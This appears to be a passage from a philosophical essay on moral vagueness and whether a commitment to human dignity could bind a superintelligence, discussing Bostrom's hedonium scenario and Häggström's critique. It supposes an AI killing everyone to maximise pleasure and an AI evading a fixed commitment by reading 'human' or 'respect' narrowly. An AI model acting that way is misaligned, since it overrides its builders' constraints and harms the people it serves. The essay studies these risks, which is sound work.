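The main rival view, epistemicism, is that sharp boundaries exist but people cannot find them. Watson, in *Vagueness*, defines it as the view that every application of a vague word is either true or false, even if nobody can know which. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by how words are used. Someone might guess correctly that a man is bald if he has fewer than 3,832 hairs, but the boundary would have been elsewhere if people had used "bald" slightly differently, so the guess is luck, not knowledge. Schoenfield objects that this explanation again makes the meaning of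 "permissible" depend on how the people around us talk.

Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes two further difficulties for epistemicism. First, most people think that a newly fertilised egg matters less than a cat and that a child matters far more. If there is a sharp boundary between the two, as epistemicism holds, two embryos could differ by only a few strands of protein, and yet it would be permissible to destroy one to save the cat but not the other. Permissibility would then seem less important than people thought. Second, some philosophers hold that a moral fact nobody can know cannot guide anyone, though this difficulty may not arise for a superintelligence, which might know what humans cannot. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the view and argues that several recent objections to it fail.

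The dispute makes a practical difference. If Schoenfield is right, a perfectly precise moral language would, in Dougherty's words, be "too precise" to capture reality. An AI that announced that it could kill one person to save 1,342 others, but not to save 1,341, would be making a recognisable mistake. Socrates is similarly precise in Plato's *Republic* when he puts the difference in pleasure and pain between the just man and the unjust man at 729. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, finds this comic and prefers Aristotle's advice to state the truth about such matters roughly. If the epistemicists are right, the exact number could be correct, but nobody could check it. An AI that knew where the line was could also go right up to it, as the husband in Waldron's example would like to.

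Moral vagueness also answers a common objection to principles like dignity. Wen, a philosopher at New York University, notes that many people would permit killing one person to save a billion, but not to save five. Critics say that anyone who holds this view must name the number of lives saved at which killing becomes permissible, and that any number would be arbitrary. If morality is vague, there may be no such number. A superintelligence could then accept that dignity can be overridden in an extreme catastrophe without having to name an exact threshold.

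But vagueness in "permissible" does not show that "dignity" belongs in a perfect moral language. Schoenfield also mentions a version of hedonic utilitarianism with no moral vagueness. It always requires the outcome with the most pleasure, and on this theory it is never vague which outcome that is. If the theory is true, a superintelligence can calculate its duties exactly. So the argument from moral vagueness does not help against this theory, which is the one humans have most reason to fear.

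### Doing what is right, or only what is permissible

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered building an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. If the AI could not find any moral truths, it would shut down or fall back on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses that term for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

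The proposal is dangerous if the AI succeeds. Bostrom supposes that the moral truth is hedonistic, so that an action is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything within its reach into "hedonium", matter organised to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". This AI would have understood the word "dignity" correctly and found that nothing in morality corresponded to it.

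Bostrom also considered a less demanding instruction, under which the AI chooses, from the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. Most people think morality leaves them some choice, so that a woman may spend Saturday gardening even if she could do more good at a food bank. If morality leaves an AI the same freedom, the AI may spare the human race because people would want it to, even though hedonium would be better. But on the hedonistic theory only the best action is permissible, so this instruction has the same result as the first. If human beings have dignity, however, killing them all to make room for more pleasure is impermissible, whatever an idealised humanity would prefer.

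To reduce the sacrifice, Bostrom suggested leaving the Milky Way to humans and other animals and turning the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium. He admitted that anyone who prefers this compromise does not always put morality first, but he thought they could still give morality great weight.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disputes this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the choice between the two plans affects only the Milky Way, so pleasure elsewhere cannot excuse choosing the plan that produces less of it here, just as a murderer cannot defend himself by pointing out that seven billion people are still alive. If the galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ very happy beings and Bostrom reserved it for 10²⁴ slightly less happy ones, his decision would, on the hedonistic theory, be far worse than every crime in history. Häggström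 says he shares Bostrom's preference for the compromise, but he denies that it fits with taking morality very seriously.

Häggström is right about what the hedonistic theory implies, but his comparison with murder also counts against the theory. People condemn a murderer for what he did to his victim, and would condemn him just as much if a happier person then moved into the victim's house. By that standard, the AI that kills everyone to make room for hedonium is the murderer. A superintelligence still deciding between moral theories would have to explain why so many people judge the case this way.

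### How dignity could bind a superintelligence

If dignity is a moral truth and the AI recognises it, the AI will not want to abandon it, and no further safeguard is needed. But engineers cannot make dignity true. It may be false, or true only of beings that can reason, which would exclude the infant on the ventilator. It may also be true without the AI recognising it, for example because its builders trained it to count only pleasure and pain as moral evidence.

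Dignity could also matter as evidence of what humans value. An AI trying to give people what they would want on reflection would have to consider how often they have appealed to dignity and what they were opposing. These appeals would also be evidence about morality itself under a theory described in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* entry. On this theory, the question "What is right?", so far as it means anything, is about where our present way of making decisions would lead if we improved it, for instance by knowing more.

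However, an AI can misread evidence. If it learned from behaviour, it might conclude from people's willingness to have colonoscopies, as Pinker did, that they place little value on dignity. It might also discover that people would stop believing in dignity if they knew more, in which case their present belief would count for little. Schoenfield mentions in a footnote that philosophers disagree about how far other people's moral opinions can justify one's own. A superintelligence might give human opinions about ethics as little weight as a surgeon gives a child's opinions about surgery. It would have less reason to dismiss the agreement that slavery and torture are wrong, which people have reached from theories that conflict on almost everything else.

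The remaining option is for builders to make respect for dignity a fixed commitment, which the AI keeps whatever it later concludes about ethics. This works even if the claim that humans have dignity is false, or if it is true and the AI never recognizes that. But if the builders only told the AI to respect human dignity, the AI would decide what that meant. If they wrote an exact rule instead, they would have to get it right before they knew what the AI would be able to do.

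The AI also has to keep the commitment. Many writers on superintelligence expect an advanced agent to preserve its final goals, since it would achieve them less well if it changed them. Häggström finds this plausible but notes that it is unproven. If an AI that also has the goal of following moral truth concludes that dignity is a mistake, it will have what it regards as a moral reason to evade the commitment, perhaps by reading "human" or "respect" as narrowly as Bybee read "severe pain".

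A commitment that holds can also do harm. According to *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), builders who align an AI to fixed values risk locking in an incorrect morality, but if they let everything evolve freely, its values may drift away from anything people would recognise as moral. The essay proposes preserving a few fundamental principles and letting the AI correct the rest. Choosing those principles is hard. If engineers had locked in the Catholic understanding of dignity in 2017, their machine would still permit executions in rare cases. With the French court's understanding, no one like Manuel Wackenheim could ever take his job back. "Never kill people to make room for happier beings" is safer to lock in than "respect human dignity", because it is clearer and people are less likely to regret it.

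The table shows what humans would keep if the superintelligence acted on its moral conclusions, and what a fixed commitment to human dignity could add if that commitment held. Dignity is vindicated if the AI finds that every human being has a worth that others may not trade away, revised if it finds a similar worth with a different scope, and eliminated if it finds neither.

| Outcome | What the AI concludes | What humans keep | What a fixed commitment could add |
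|---|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | Every human being has this worth | Protection in all the clear cases | Insurance in case the AI later changes its mind wrongly |
| Revised to cover more beings | Some digital minds have it too | Protection from being killed or degraded, but no priority over those minds | Priority for humans, at the other minds' expense |
| Revised to cover fewer beings | Only those who can reason have it | Protection for most adults, while infants and unconscious patients depend on other principles | Protection for the people left out |
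| Eliminated, but morality leaves a choice | No one has it, and several courses of action are permissible | Whatever humanity would want on reflection, if the AI follows those wishes | A minimum that does not depend on those wishes |
| Eliminated, and morality leaves no choice | Only the action with the best total result is permissible | Nothing certain, including their lives | Their lives, for as long as the AI keeps the commitment |
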